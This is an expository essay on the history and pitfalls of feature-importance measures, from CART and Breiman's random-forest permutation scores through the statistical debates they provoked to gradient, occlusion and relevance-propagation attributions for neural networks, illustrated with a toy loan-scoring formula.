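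The simplest importance score adds up a feature's gains over all the nodes where the tree splits on it, weighting each gain by the share of cases that reach the node. With this score, one feature can hide another. Suppose the file also records late fees, which are closely correlated with missed payments. A split on late fees would put 33 of the 40 defaults in one group of 50 and 7 in the other, for a gain of 0.135. The tree never uses this split because splitting on missed payments gives a slightly larger gain, so late fees would score zero.

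The CART measure addresses this with surrogate splits. At each node, for each feature the tree did not use, the program finds the split that sends the most cases the same way as the chosen split. The program can use these surrogates when a case has no value for the chosen feature. To measure importance, it adds up the gains that each feature's surrogates would have earned across the nodes, then scales the scores so that the highest is 100. In the example, missed payments score 100 and late fees 75.

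A late-fee score of 75 and a score of zero are both reasonable, because they measure different things. Olshen distinguishes several senses of importance. A feature might predict the outcome accurately by itself, or leaving it out might make predictions from the remaining features less accurate. Late fees are important in the first sense, but much less so in the second. The CART measure is closer to the first, since it gives credit for splits that the tree never made.

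Tree programs soon offered importance rankings. *Tree-Structured Classification via Generalized Discriminant Analysis* (Loh and Vanichsetakul, 1986) described a rival program, FACT, which also ranked the variables by importance.

### Shuffling the left-out cases

After retiring from Berkeley in 1993, Breiman worked mainly on combining trees. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes an algorithm that grows each tree on a different random sample of the training cases and chooses among only a few randomly selected features at each node. The trees then vote. His essay reports an error of 3.4% for a forest and 12.4% for a single tree on one dataset of letters. The gain was small on other data, such as a diabetes dataset where the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

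Cutler believes that Breiman never produced a practical program for boosting, a competing way to combine trees, because he wanted results that were useful for data analysis as well as prediction. Once he had random forests, he stopped inventing algorithms and worked on getting more information out of the forest.

His permutation measure takes advantage of the way a forest samples its training data. For each tree, the algorithm draws as many cases as the training set contains, putting each case back after drawing it. Some cases come up several times and about a third never come up. These left-out cases act as a test set for that tree. The importance of feature m is then computed as follows:

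1. Grow a tree, run its left-out cases down it, and record its vote on each one.
2. Shuffle the values of feature m among the left-out cases, leaving everything else alone, and record the tree's votes again.
3. Repeat for every tree in the forest.
4. For each case, take the majority vote of the trees that left it out, once from the ordinary votes and once from the votes after shuffling.
5. Compare both sets of majority votes with the true classes, and report the percentage increase in the error rate.

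If shuffling raises the error rate from 10% to 15%, the feature's importance is 50%. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall distribution the same but breaks its connection with the target and the other features. The method doesn't require retraining the forest or setting aside a test set.

In one example, Breiman used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the error. A forest trained on only that issue had an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, so in this case the importance score was a good guide to which votes were needed to predict party.

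The diabetes data, which cover 768 people and eight features, were less straightforward. Feature 2 ranked as by far the most important, followed by 8 and then 6. The error was 23.1% with all the features and 29.7% with feature 2 alone. Adding feature 8 reduced the latter only to 29.4%, while adding the lower-ranked feature 6 reduced it to 26.4%.

Breiman, who called his approach "only a beginning", attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two features are identical and useful, a forest will use them about equally often, and shuffling either one will reduce its accuracy by the same amount. But if a new forest is trained with one of them, adding the other won't improve its accuracy. Shuffling measures how much an existing forest relies on a feature, whereas retraining measures how much the feature adds to the rest.

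Breiman and Cutler also offered a faster score, now known as Gini importance. It adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce Gini impurity across all the trees. A forest needs surrogates less than a single tree does, because each node considers a random selection of features and can split on late fees when missed payments are not among them. But Gini importance is calculated from the training cases, so a feature can get credit for splits that don't help with new ones. Only the permutation measure directly captures lost predictive accuracy.

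### Friedman's boosted trees

Friedman was a particle physicist who met Breiman in 1976 and soon began consulting for the same firm. In a 1999 report on what he called gradient boosting, he grew trees one after another, each designed to correct the errors left by the previous ones. The resulting model is a sum of many small trees and is as hard to interpret as a random forest.

Friedman adapted the simpler score from single trees to measure importance. For each feature, he added up the reductions in squared error from all the splits on it and averaged these sums over the trees. He then took the square root, which puts the score on the scale of the prediction, and set the largest score to 100. Breiman noted that Friedman had built his forest differently but obtained similar information about the features.

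An importance score doesn't tell a reader whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Friedman's partial dependence plot does. To draw it for income, the analyst sets every applicant's income to the same value, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of incomes gives a curve:

PD(v) = average over all cases of f(v, the case's other features)

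The averaging is a form of marginal removal, so it carries the same risk of creating unrealistic combinations of feature values. The plot was a more direct substitute for a regression coefficient than any importance score, because it shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect.

### The loan score again

The toy lender's score was f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, where a stands for the job and b for the home. The model is exact, so its error is zero before any shuffling.

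Shuffling a gives half the applicants the wrong value. A wrong value changes the score by 10 for someone without a home and by 40 for a home owner. The average squared error is therefore (100 + 1,600)/2 = 850 among the affected applicants and 425 among all applicants. A wrong value of b changes the score by 20 or 50, so shuffling b raises the average squared error by (400 + 2,500)/4 = 725. Breiman's percentage increase is undefined here because it divides by the original error, which is zero.

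These figures are twice the total Sobol' indices of 212.5 and 362.5 from the previous section, because Sobol' halves the average squared change. Like those indices, they count the bonus in full for each feature.

A regression tree, which uses squared error instead of the Gini index, divides the credit differently. Splitting on b first reduces the variance by 306.25, and splitting both groups on a then removes the remaining 212.5. If the tree splits on a first, a gets only 156.25 and b gets 362.5.

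| Measure | Job (a) | Home (b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 425 | 725 | 1,150 |
| Split credit, tree that starts with b | 212.5 | 306.25 | 518.75 |
| Split credit, tree that starts with a | 156.25 | 362.5 | 518.75 |
| Average of the two trees | 184.375 | 334.375 | 518.75 |

The split credits always sum to the variance of the score, but whichever feature comes second gets all the credit for the bonus. Kruskal and Grömping faced the same problem of order in regression. A single tree would always start with b, because b gives the larger immediate gain. A forest that chose the first feature by coin toss would average the two orders, and its credits would equal the Shapley shares in the previous section. For this lender, at least, the randomness Breiman introduced to improve predictions would also divide the credit for the bonus evenly.

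The partial dependence plot for *a* rises by 25 points, from 10 without a job to 35 with one. This average is correct, but no individual applicant gains 25 points, since a job adds 10 points for someone without a home and 40 for a home owner.

### The hepatitis patients

Breiman uses three datasets in his essay to argue that a forest can provide better information than a data model. One records the activity of 4,682 genes in 81 samples from a lymphoma study, and the forest gave each gene an importance score without any preliminary selection. Another covers 345 patients with liver disorders. A forest ranked three blood tests as the most important and split the severe cases into two groups, one with high values on those tests and one with low values.

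He gave the most detail on the third, which covers 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features each. Thirty-two patients died and 123 survived, so predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Peter Gregory of the Stanford Medical School had earlier concluded that features 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. In 1983, Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection procedure on 500 random resamples of the patients. None of the four features was selected in more than 60% of the resamples, and Diaconis and Efron warned against taking Gregory's choice too seriously.

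Breiman first fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of death. He estimated its error by holding out a random 10% of the patients for testing and averaging over 100 such runs. He ranked the features in the usual way, by dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation. Features 7 and 11 stood out, but a regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone would survive.

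He then grew a random forest and shuffled each feature in turn. This picked out features 12 and 17 instead, and a forest using either one alone kept most of the accuracy.

| Features used | Logistic regression error | Random forest error |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 17.4% | 12.3% |
| 7 and 11 | 22.9% | – |
| 12 only | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| 17 only | 19.3% | 14.3% |

Using features 12 and 17 together did no better than using only one of them. The two were highly correlated, which also explained the resampling result. When one appeared in a model, the other tended to drop out, so neither was selected very often. At least one of them appeared in seven of the ten resamples for which Diaconis and Efron had listed the selected features. Gregory's choice of feature 12 therefore looked better than their warning had implied.

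Breiman suspected that the correlation had also misled the logistic regression, but deleting either feature changed little. When he applied his permutation measure to the logistic regression, features 12 and 17 were still not among the top three. The measure could therefore identify them only when applied to a model that already used them well.

He concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the process behind the data. The hepatitis results support this in one respect, since the features the forest relied on predicted far better on their own than the two with the largest logistic coefficients. But he overstated the results when he claimed that a single feature provides virtually all of the predictive power, because feature 12 or 17 alone reduces the error from 20.6% to 14.3%, about three quarters of the improvement the forest achieves with all the features.

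The results also don't show that data models are the wrong tool. A logistic regression on feature 12 alone has an error of 15.7%, which is better than logistic regression on all 19 features and close to the forest's 14.3% with feature 12 alone. Logistic regression seems to have done worse with all 19 features because there were only 155 patients. The error rates of the two full models differ by 5.1 percentage points, or about eight patients. Breiman also chose features 12 and 17 using the same patients he then tested them on, so their individual error rates are probably somewhat too low.

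Even if the ranking is right, a doctor can't learn from it whether changing either feature would help a patient. Breiman refers to the features only by number, 12 and 17, and doesn't discuss what they measure.

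## What statisticians disputed about variable importance

*Statistical Science* printed Breiman's essay with four comments and his reply. Two of the commenters, Bradley Efron and Bruce Hoadley, doubted that a feature's "importance" had a definite meaning, and Breiman admitted that he had no satisfactory definition. Statisticians later found that his measure of importance can be badly wrong when features are correlated.

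### Cox and the starting point

David Cox disagreed with Breiman most. He complained that Breiman started from data, whereas he himself would start from "an issue, a question or a scientific hypothesis". He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box can be the better tool when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in flood warnings or short-term economic forecasts. But he noted that people often want predictions for conditions the data don't cover. One of his examples was how yearly cancer incidence in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%.

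Cox's example shows a limit of the permutation measure, although he didn't discuss that measure himself. Suppose a model predicts cancer from medical records, and shuffling the X-ray column raises its error. The column then helps to predict cancer among patients treated under current practice. Sick people have more X-rays, so the column may help partly because it reflects the illness that led to the X-ray. The score doesn't measure how many cancers would be prevented by cutting the number of X-rays. Cox wanted each parameter in a model to have a clear meaning in the subject, and he thought statisticians should avoid automatic variable selection where they could.

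Breiman replied that he had never worked on a project that began with a lot of data and no objective. He agreed with Cox about the X-rays, and thought it reasonable to combine a simple model with knowledge of the subject when the data bear only indirectly on a question. But he complained that Cox's side didn't test its models by prediction. He cited a chapter by Cox and Wermuth that gave no predictive accuracy for any of its four analyses. One of them covered 68 diabetes patients with seven features and had an R² of 0.34.

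Olshen, who wrote the CART book with Breiman, later said in his memoir that he had preferred Cox's starting point for years. But he thought Breiman was right about survival analysis, where predicting how long the next patient will live matters far more than testing a hypothesis about past patients.

### Efron's question

Efron and Diaconis had published the resampling analysis of the hepatitis data that Breiman reinterpreted. Breiman had noted that feature 12 or 17 appeared in seven of the ten printed resamples. Efron replied in his comment that one or the other appeared in 60% of all the simulations, but that feature 19 alone appeared in 59%, more than any other single feature. Breiman's forest had singled out features 12 and 17 but not 19. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important" or "not important".

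Resampling measures how often a selection procedure keeps a feature, while shuffling measures how much one forest relies on it. A feature that adds a little information to the other features in most resamples could be kept often but have a low shuffling score.

Efron also thought Breiman overstated the role of prediction. Gregory had wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis as well as predict which patients would die, and Efron believed that most statistical studies ultimately aim to identify causes. Breiman answered that nobody should trust a model to identify causes if it predicts only slightly better than guessing that every patient survives. This is a good reason to distrust weak models, but Breiman added that the more accurately a model predicts, the more faith an analyst can put in the features it relies on. That second claim is harder to accept if the aim is to find causes,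 because a feature can predict an outcome well without causing it, as wet ground does with rain.

### Hoadley's missing variable

Hoadley worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit scoring company. He liked Breiman's measure and suggested using it to build accurate models in which no feature was much more important than the others. Such a model would be more likely to keep working if one feature's relationship with the outcome changed.

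Hoadley then asked whether importance could be measured at all. He based his argument on what he called the "Ping-Pong theorem". If Breiman knew how well Fair, Isaac's best model performed, he could build a forest that beat it. If Fair, Isaac then knew how well the forest performed, it could add features and beat the forest. Hoadley inferred that if x₁ is important in one accurate model, someone could find an algorithm and a set of inputs without x₁ that predict equally well, so x₁ would be unimportant in that second model.

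The "theorem" is a generalisation from experience, and it fails if no other input carries the information in x₁. But large credit files contain many overlapping records, so Hoadley had some grounds for it. On one dataset, all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. The model he chose was excellent, but only one of its 162 weights was statistically significant.

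Breiman's reply to Hoadley addressed two other points but did not address this one. He discussed importance in his reply to Efron, where he wrote that its meaning had puzzled him "on and off for quite a while". Statisticians had always defined importance by a procedure, such as searching for the best subset of features or comparing a coefficient with its standard error, and he thought both procedures could mislead. He preferred to define a feature as important if deleting it seriously harms predictive accuracy.

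Breiman saw a difficulty with judging a feature's importance by deleting it. If two features are highly correlated, deleting either one does little harm to the predictions, but deleting both may do a lot. He claimed that his forest measure "spots both variables", but conceded that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition and said the problem "begs for research".

Breiman defined a feature's importance by the effect of deleting it, but he measured importance by only shuffling the feature's values. He treated this difference as an advantage for correlated features, although shuffling is least reliable for those features.

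### Applicants who don't exist

Suppose the toy lender's two features are always equal, so everyone with a steady job owns a home and nobody else does. Half the applicants have both and score 60, and the rest have neither and score 0. A learning algorithm trained on only these two kinds of applicant could fit their scores perfectly with many different formulas.

Shuffling a gives half the applicants a value that no longer matches b. The shuffled file therefore contains people with a home and no job, and people with a job and no home. No such applicants exist, so the model's predictions for them depend on how the algorithm happened to fill the gap. Write f(1,0) for the prediction with only a job and f(0,1) for the prediction with only a home. The average squared error then rises by

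shuffling a: [(60 − f(0,1))² + f(1,0)²] / 4

shuffling b: [(60 − f(1,0))² + f(0,1)²] / 4

Each of the following models makes no errors at all on the real applicants.

| Model | Prediction, job only | Prediction, home only | Rise after shuffling a | Rise after shuffling b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a + 20b + 30ab | 10 | 20 | 425 | 725 |
| 60a | 60 | 0 | 1,800 | 0 |
| 30a + 30b | 30 | 30 | 450 | 450 |
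| 60ab | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 100a − 40b | 100 | −40 | 5,000 | 800 |

The job is the less important feature in one model, the only important one in another, and as important as the home in two more. No amount of data on real applicants could show which ranking is right. Larger weights that cancel each other, as in the last row, could make the scores arbitrarily high.

The table also limits Breiman's claim that shuffling identifies both of two correlated features. Because a forest of regression trees chooses features at random, it would split on a in about half of its trees and on b in the rest. Its average prediction would be close to 30a + 30b, so shuffling would give both features the same positive score. A single tree would learn either 60a or 60b, and shuffling would identify only the feature that tree used.

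Statisticians including Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch have objected to shuffling because it tests a model on cases unlike any in its training data. The objection is weaker if the lender wrote the formula by hand, because such a formula defines a score for every combination, and 425 and 725 correctly describe how it would respond. In a learned model, the same predictions may be artifacts of the learning algorithm, and a reader who takes them as facts about borrowers will be misled.

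Even when features are uncorrelated, their scores don't reliably show which ones are associated with the outcome. The two coins from the first section are independent of each other, and neither predicts the outcome on its own, yet shuffling either one ruins a perfect model's predictions. Ewald and colleagues show that a positive score implies an association only if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome, which analysts can rarely assume.

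A score of zero can mislead too. If a feature affects only how widely the outcome varies, and not its average, using it does not help a model trained to minimise squared error. The feature's score will be zero even though it is related to the outcome.

### Repairs

One repair replaces marginal removal with conditional removal. Ewald and colleagues credit Strobl and colleagues with a version for random forests. In the lender's case, this version would swap job records only among home owners, or only among people who don't own homes. Molnar and colleagues later extended the idea to any model, using trees to learn how the features depend on each other. König and colleagues let the analyst choose which features to hold fixed. A doctor could use their version to check whether a set of cheap blood tests can replace an expensive one.

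Another repair is to retrain the model without the feature. Lei and colleagues introduced this as "leave one covariate out", or LOCO. It compares the error of the full model with that of the retrained one, so it is close to the definition Breiman gave in his reply to Efron. With squared error and a linear regression, it measures the same thing as Darlington's older "usefulness", the gain in R² when a feature is added last.

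To compare these methods, suppose that 45% of the lender's applicants have both a job and a home, 45% have neither, 5% have only a job and 5% have only a home. The two features then agree for 90% of applicants. The next table uses the lender's exact formula and assumes that the retrained models predict as well as possible.

| Applicants for whom a = b | Ordinary shuffling (a, b) | Conditional shuffling (a, b) | Retraining (a, b) |
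|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 425, 725 | 425, 725 | 212.5, 362.5 |
| 90% | 425, 725 | 153, 261 | 76.5, 130.5 |
| 100% | 425, 725 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ordinary shuffling gives the same scores in every row because it doesn't depend on the link between the features. Conditional shuffling changes fewer values as the link gets stronger. In the 90% row, nine out of ten home owners have jobs, so shuffling job records among home owners changes only 18% of their records, compared with 50% under ordinary shuffling. Retraining gives half the conditional score because the new model replaces the missing value with its best guess, which adds half as much error as a random draw.

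The zeros in the last row correctly show that the lender can do without either feature if it keeps the other. But it would be a mistake to conclude that neither feature matters, since a model with neither would have an error of 900. Olshen allowed for this case by suggesting that a variable might count as important if it and a set of other variables can predict each other and the set as a whole is important. Au and colleagues measure the importance of whole groups of features, which works well if the analyst knows which features belong together.

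Ordinary shuffling is still practical because it works with any model and requires neither retraining nor an estimate of how the features depend on each other. In a study of 6,033 genes, leaving out each gene in turn would mean training 6,033 extra models. Conditional shuffling would require an estimate of how each gene depends on the other 6,032, perhaps from only a hundred patients. Retraining also adds noise, because the new model may differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. These advantages make shuffling useful for a quick check of a model, but they don't make its scores better evidence about the world.

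### Importance without a particular model

The scores so far describe fitted models. Williamson and colleagues, building on retraining, treat importance as a fact about a population, which a fitted model only helps to estimate. Raskutti and colleagues write the definition in terms of the best predictions that a class of models can make:

importance of feature j = lowest achievable error without j − lowest achievable error with every feature

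A feature's importance can be defined as the increase in prediction error when the feature is left out. This increase is a fixed number for a given population, class of models and measure of error, so an estimate of it can have a confidence interval. An analyst can train one model with the feature and another without it, then compare their errors on each held-out case. The average difference estimates the importance, and the spread of the differences shows how uncertain the estimate is.

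For the lender's job feature in the 90% case, the true value is 76.5. With 400 held-out applicants and two models that each predict as well as possible, a typical 95% interval would run from about 49 to 104. About 90% of the average comes from the roughly 40 applicants who have only a job or only a home. The other applicants provide almost no information about whether the job matters once the lender knows about the home. If the two features always agreed, no applicants would be informative, and the importance would be exactly zero.

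The definition partly answers Hoadley's argument. For a fixed set of inputs, a feature's importance no longer depends on which accurate model an analyst builds. But Hoadley also allowed for new inputs, which may make a previously indispensable feature redundant.

### Efron's genes

Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, returned to the dispute with an example that supports Hoadley. By "attribution" he means deciding which individual features matter, traditionally with significance tests. His data recorded the activity of 6,033 genes in each of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. He trained a random forest on half the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51.

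The forest gave 348 genes a positive importance score. Efron deleted the highest-ranked gene and trained a new forest, then deleted the top five, the top ten and so on. No forest made more than three errors. With all 348 genes gone, the new forest made none. It relied on 364 other genes, and when he deleted those too, the next forest made one error.

Efron's experiment shows that the first forest's list of 348 genes was a poor guide to which genes matter in prostate cancer, since a forest could predict equally well without any of them. A biologist who considered only those genes would have missed 364 others that were about as good candidates. The experiment doesn't show that the scores misdescribed the first forest, and because Efron used Gini importance, it doesn't test shuffling directly.

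His explanation is that prediction is easier than attribution because it can add up many weak signals. He supports this with a simplified model in which most genes are useless and a few each have the same small effect. If the number of useless genes grows a hundredfold, accurate prediction requires about ten times as many useful genes, but attribution requires about a hundred times as many.

Prediction is also less sensitive to poor estimates. When Efron estimates the centre of a bell curve from 25 observations, the median's squared error is 57% larger than the mean's. The difference is only 2% when he uses the median and mean to predict the next observation, because most of the error then comes from random variation in that observation.

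He also tried the lasso, a form of regression that keeps only a few features. It predicted much less accurately than the forest, making 13 errors in the same test. Yet when he fitted it to all 102 men, the activity of its 29 most influential genes differed strongly between patients and controls. Efron thought this gave useful indications of which genes were important. The result is a counterexample of sorts to Breiman's rule that more accurate models provide more reliable information. The evidence is limited, though, because nobody knows which genes matter here, and the check shows only that two traditional methods broadly agree.

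A further experiment supports Cox's worry about changing conditions. Efron trained the forest on the men with the lowest identification numbers, rather than on a random selection, and tested it on the rest. It misclassified 12 of 51. He suspects that the study recruited the men in roughly that order and that its methods changed slightly over time. Any importance score based on a random test set could therefore credit genes that are useful for prediction only under such temporary conditions.

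Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, objects to the same practice. Testing on held-out cases assumes that those cases are statistically equivalent to the new cases that matter. He considers this assumption reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where a result has to hold up across different experiments, instruments and sometimes species. He also thinks Breiman judged data models by an impossible standard, since a model can describe regularities in the data for a particular purpose without being a literal account of how the data arose.

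Breiman's critics also gave him credit. Efron admits that Breiman foresaw the success of prediction algorithms better than Efron himself did. Gelman (2021), in *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling*, agrees with Breiman that flexible prediction is valuable for complex problems and mainly faults him for dismissing Bayesian methods. Gelman doesn't discuss variable importance, but he repeats Breiman's observation that even a logistic regression is hard to understand when it has several features. If so, critics of random forests can't assume that ordinary regression coefficients provide a clear standard of importance.

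### Defining unimportance

In a late response to Breiman's call for a theory, Raskutti and colleagues proposed a null importance framework with several definitions of an unimportant feature. They don't claim that any one definition is correct for every purpose, but they prove that some of the definitions agree under certain conditions.

For instance, a feature that a function doesn't use should also add no information about the outcome once the other features are known. The converse holds if the features determine the outcome exactly, no feature is redundant, and some technical conditions are met. It fails for the lender whose two features always agree, because one of them is redundant. The lender's formula uses the job, but the job adds nothing once the lender knows about the home.

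Similarly, a feature that doesn't improve the best achievable prediction adds no information about the outcome, provided that the models are flexible enough and the measure of error is lowest only when the whole predicted distribution is right. Squared error doesn't meet the second condition, because the prediction that minimizes it depends only on the outcome's average. A feature that affects only the spread of the outcome can therefore get a score of zero.

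The choice of definition has practical consequences for fairness. Raskutti and colleagues point out that common fairness rules each require a protected attribute, such as sex, to be irrelevant in a different sense. Demographic parity requires a lender's scores to be statistically independent of sex. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on sex would not change the scores. A model can satisfy one rule and break the other, and a statistician can't determine from an importance score which rule the lender should follow.

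The framework provides only part of the definition Breiman wanted. It specifies when a feature has no importance, but not how to divide credit between two features that both matter, so it doesn't settle how to divide the lender's 30-point bonus.

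## Relevance maps for neural networks

Neural network researchers usually scored inputs by reading importance from a network's weights or by tracing one prediction back to its inputs, rather than by measuring lost accuracy as Breiman did. When the inputs were the pixels of a photograph, they could show the scores as a picture.

### Reading the weights

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. One common function, the rectifier, replaces negative sums with zero. Backpropagation, the usual training method, works backwards from the output to find how a small change in each weight would affect the error.

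Bau describes an early attempt to interpret a trained network, from the 1986 paper that revived interest in backpropagation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wanted a plausible model of the brain. They examined the weights of a small network that had learned to recognise symmetric rows of pixels, and found that it used a correct method they could understand.

A small network can also compute the toy lender's score, where a stands for a steady job and b for a home:

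f = 10a + 20b + 30 × max(0, a + b − 1)

The last term is a rectifier unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1. It outputs 1 for an applicant with both a job and a home and 0 for everyone else, so the four scores are the same as before.

In 1991, G. D. Garson proposed a way to turn a neural network's weights into importance scores for its inputs, in a magazine article listed in R Documentation's *garson {NeuralNetTools}*. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives the formula and applies it to six inputs of a chemical process. For each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output), Garson's method divides the absolute value of the unit's output weight among the inputs, in proportion to the absolute values of their weights into the unit. It then adds up each input's shares and converts the totals to percentages.

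For the lender, the terms 10a and 20b can be treated as units with one input each. The job gets 10 from its own unit and half of the shared unit's 30, for a total of 25. The home gets 20 from its own unit and the other 15 from the shared unit, for a total of 35. This makes the job's importance 42% and the home's 58%.

Garson's method ignores the signs of the weights, so its percentages would be the same if owning a home lowered the score by 20 instead of raising it. According to CRAN, the public archive of R packages, its version of the method also handles only networks with one hidden layer and one output. An alternative named after the ecologist Julian Olden keeps the signs. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products for each input, which gives 40 for the job and 50 for the home.

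*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* tested such measures on simulated data with a known order of importance. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for the products of weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other approaches. Garson's method, which ecologists used most, did worst. The test has the same weakness as Cickovic and Serafino's, since it compared the estimated rankings with the order of importance in the data, not in the fitted network. Chemists have also used Garson's formula, for example to rank two electrical currents in *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*.

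### The slope at one case

A network's weights are the same for every input, so measures based on them alone can't explain why it gave one applicant a particular score. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature increases from its current value. They noted that feature selection and most work on neural networks had considered only the whole dataset.

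To apply this to the lender, let a and b take any value between 0 and 1, such as the share of the year an applicant worked and the share of the home they own. With the original formula, f = 10a + 20b + 30ab, the slopes are

slope for a = 10 + 30b

slope for b = 20 + 30a

The slopes are 40 and 50 for the applicant with a = b = 1, and 10 and 20 for the empty file. In the first section, removing each fact from a full file gave the first pair of numbers, and adding each fact to an empty file gave the second. The slopes match these numbers because the score changes linearly with each feature when the other is fixed. For a curved function, the slope describes only a small change.

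Baehrens and colleagues were interested in drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to modify a promising compound. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They then computed the gradient for each of 4,512 other compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures were toxic. Nine of those had generally positive gradients, and the tenth was rare in the data. Five substructures known to counteract toxicity ranked near the bottom on average.

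The local scores also showed an exception that an average would hide. Epoxides, a group of reactive substructures, usually make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but they do not have this effect in steroids. For nearly all steroids with an epoxide, the slope was just below zero. Toxicologists had known about this exception since 1983, but the classifier had not been given that information.

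A slope describes the classifier whether or not its prediction is correct, which makes it useful for examining mistakes.

Baehrens and colleagues pointed out a weakness of their own method. A classifier's output peaks where it is most confident, so the slope there is zero for every feature. Something similar happens if the lender caps scores at 50. The applicant with both a job and a home would otherwise score 60, so a small change in either leaves the score at 50. Both slopes are therefore zero, even though losing the job would lower the score by 30 points.

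### Photographs

Neural networks became the leading method for recognising objects in photographs after 2012. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a linear model, where a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the gradient.

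Their saliency map gives each pixel the size of its slope, ignoring the sign. Colour images have three values per pixel, so they took the largest of the three:

saliency of a pixel = largest |slope of the class score| over its colour values

Computing a saliency map with Simonyan and colleagues' method takes only one backward pass through the network, with the same algorithm used in training. They acknowledged that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique before.

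"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether saliency maps could locate objects, even though the network had learned only from labels for whole images. The 5% of pixels with the highest saliency served as a sample of the object, and the lowest 30% as a sample of the background. A separate program then used colour to find the rest of the object. This method had an error of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from marked locations. The maps clearly contained some information about where objects were, but the result also depended on the colour program. In addition, a network may recognise a boat partly from the water, and a map that accurately showed this would score worse for including the water.

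In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) asked whether a network classifies an image by the object itself or by its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. At some of those positions, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, one internal unit responded most strongly to lettering on the car, but the final answer depended more on a wheel.

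This method, called occlusion, measures the effect of a large change, so it still works where the slope is zero. It needs a separate run for each position of the square, and the result depends on the square's size and colour. Like shuffling, it also creates inputs unlike most of the training data, such as a dog with a grey square for a face. Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network with random parts of some images blanked out, which should make it less likely to respond oddly to a missing patch.

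Zeiler and Fergus also projected the activity of internal units back onto the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this was the same as computing a gradient, except at the rectifiers. A gradient stops at any unit that was inactive for the image, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's method stops negative signals on the way back.

### Accounting for the whole score

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to divide a classifier's output among the pixels, with positive numbers for evidence in favour of the class and negative numbers for evidence against it. They objected to explaining the output with a gradient, which shows how the output would change but has no direct relationship to its size. Most of them worked in Berlin, and one, Klaus-Robert Müller, had also worked on the gradient method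 with Baehrens.

Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

relevance passed from unit j to unit i = (contribution of i to j / total input to j) × relevance of j

The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixels' relevance scores sum to the network's output. This is additivity applied to a single prediction.

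In the lender's network, the applicant with a job and a home scores 60. The job's own unit gets 10, the home's gets 20 and the shared unit gets 30. The shared unit received 1 from the job, 1 from the home and −1 from its bias, a total of 1. The rule therefore passes 30 to the job, 30 to the home and −30 to the bias. The job ends up with 40 and the home with 50, a total of 90, which is 30 more than the score.

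Bach and colleagues allowed for this. One of their rules divides the bias's share among the unit's inputs, which takes 15 from each feature and leaves 25 and 35. Another treats positive and negative contributions separately, and gives the same result if only the positive ones are used. They described their method as a set of constraints that different formulas can satisfy, so an analyst has to choose one. They also warned that the numbers can add up correctly and still make no sense, for instance if every pixel gets the same sign as the output.

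Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje introduced DeepLIFT in 2017. It compares each unit's output with its output for a reference input and passes the difference back toward the inputs. With the empty file as the reference, the input to the lender's shared unit rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1. Each feature accounts for half of the rise in the input, so each gets half of the 30-point bonus, which makes the attributions 25 and 35.

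At Google, Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients in the same year, and defended it with a set of axioms. Their method moves in a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and averages the slopes along the way:

attribution of feature i = (input i − baseline i) × average slope for i along the line

On the line from the empty file to the applicant, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for the job rises steadily from 10 to 40 and averages 25. The slope for the home rises steadily from 20 to 50 and averages 35. These averages are the two attributions, and they sum to 60 because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in the function.

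| Method, for the applicant with a job and a home | Job (a) | Home (b) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the applicant | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Gradient at the empty file | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Occlusion (set one feature to 0) | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Relevance propagation, bias shared out | 25 | 35 | 60 |
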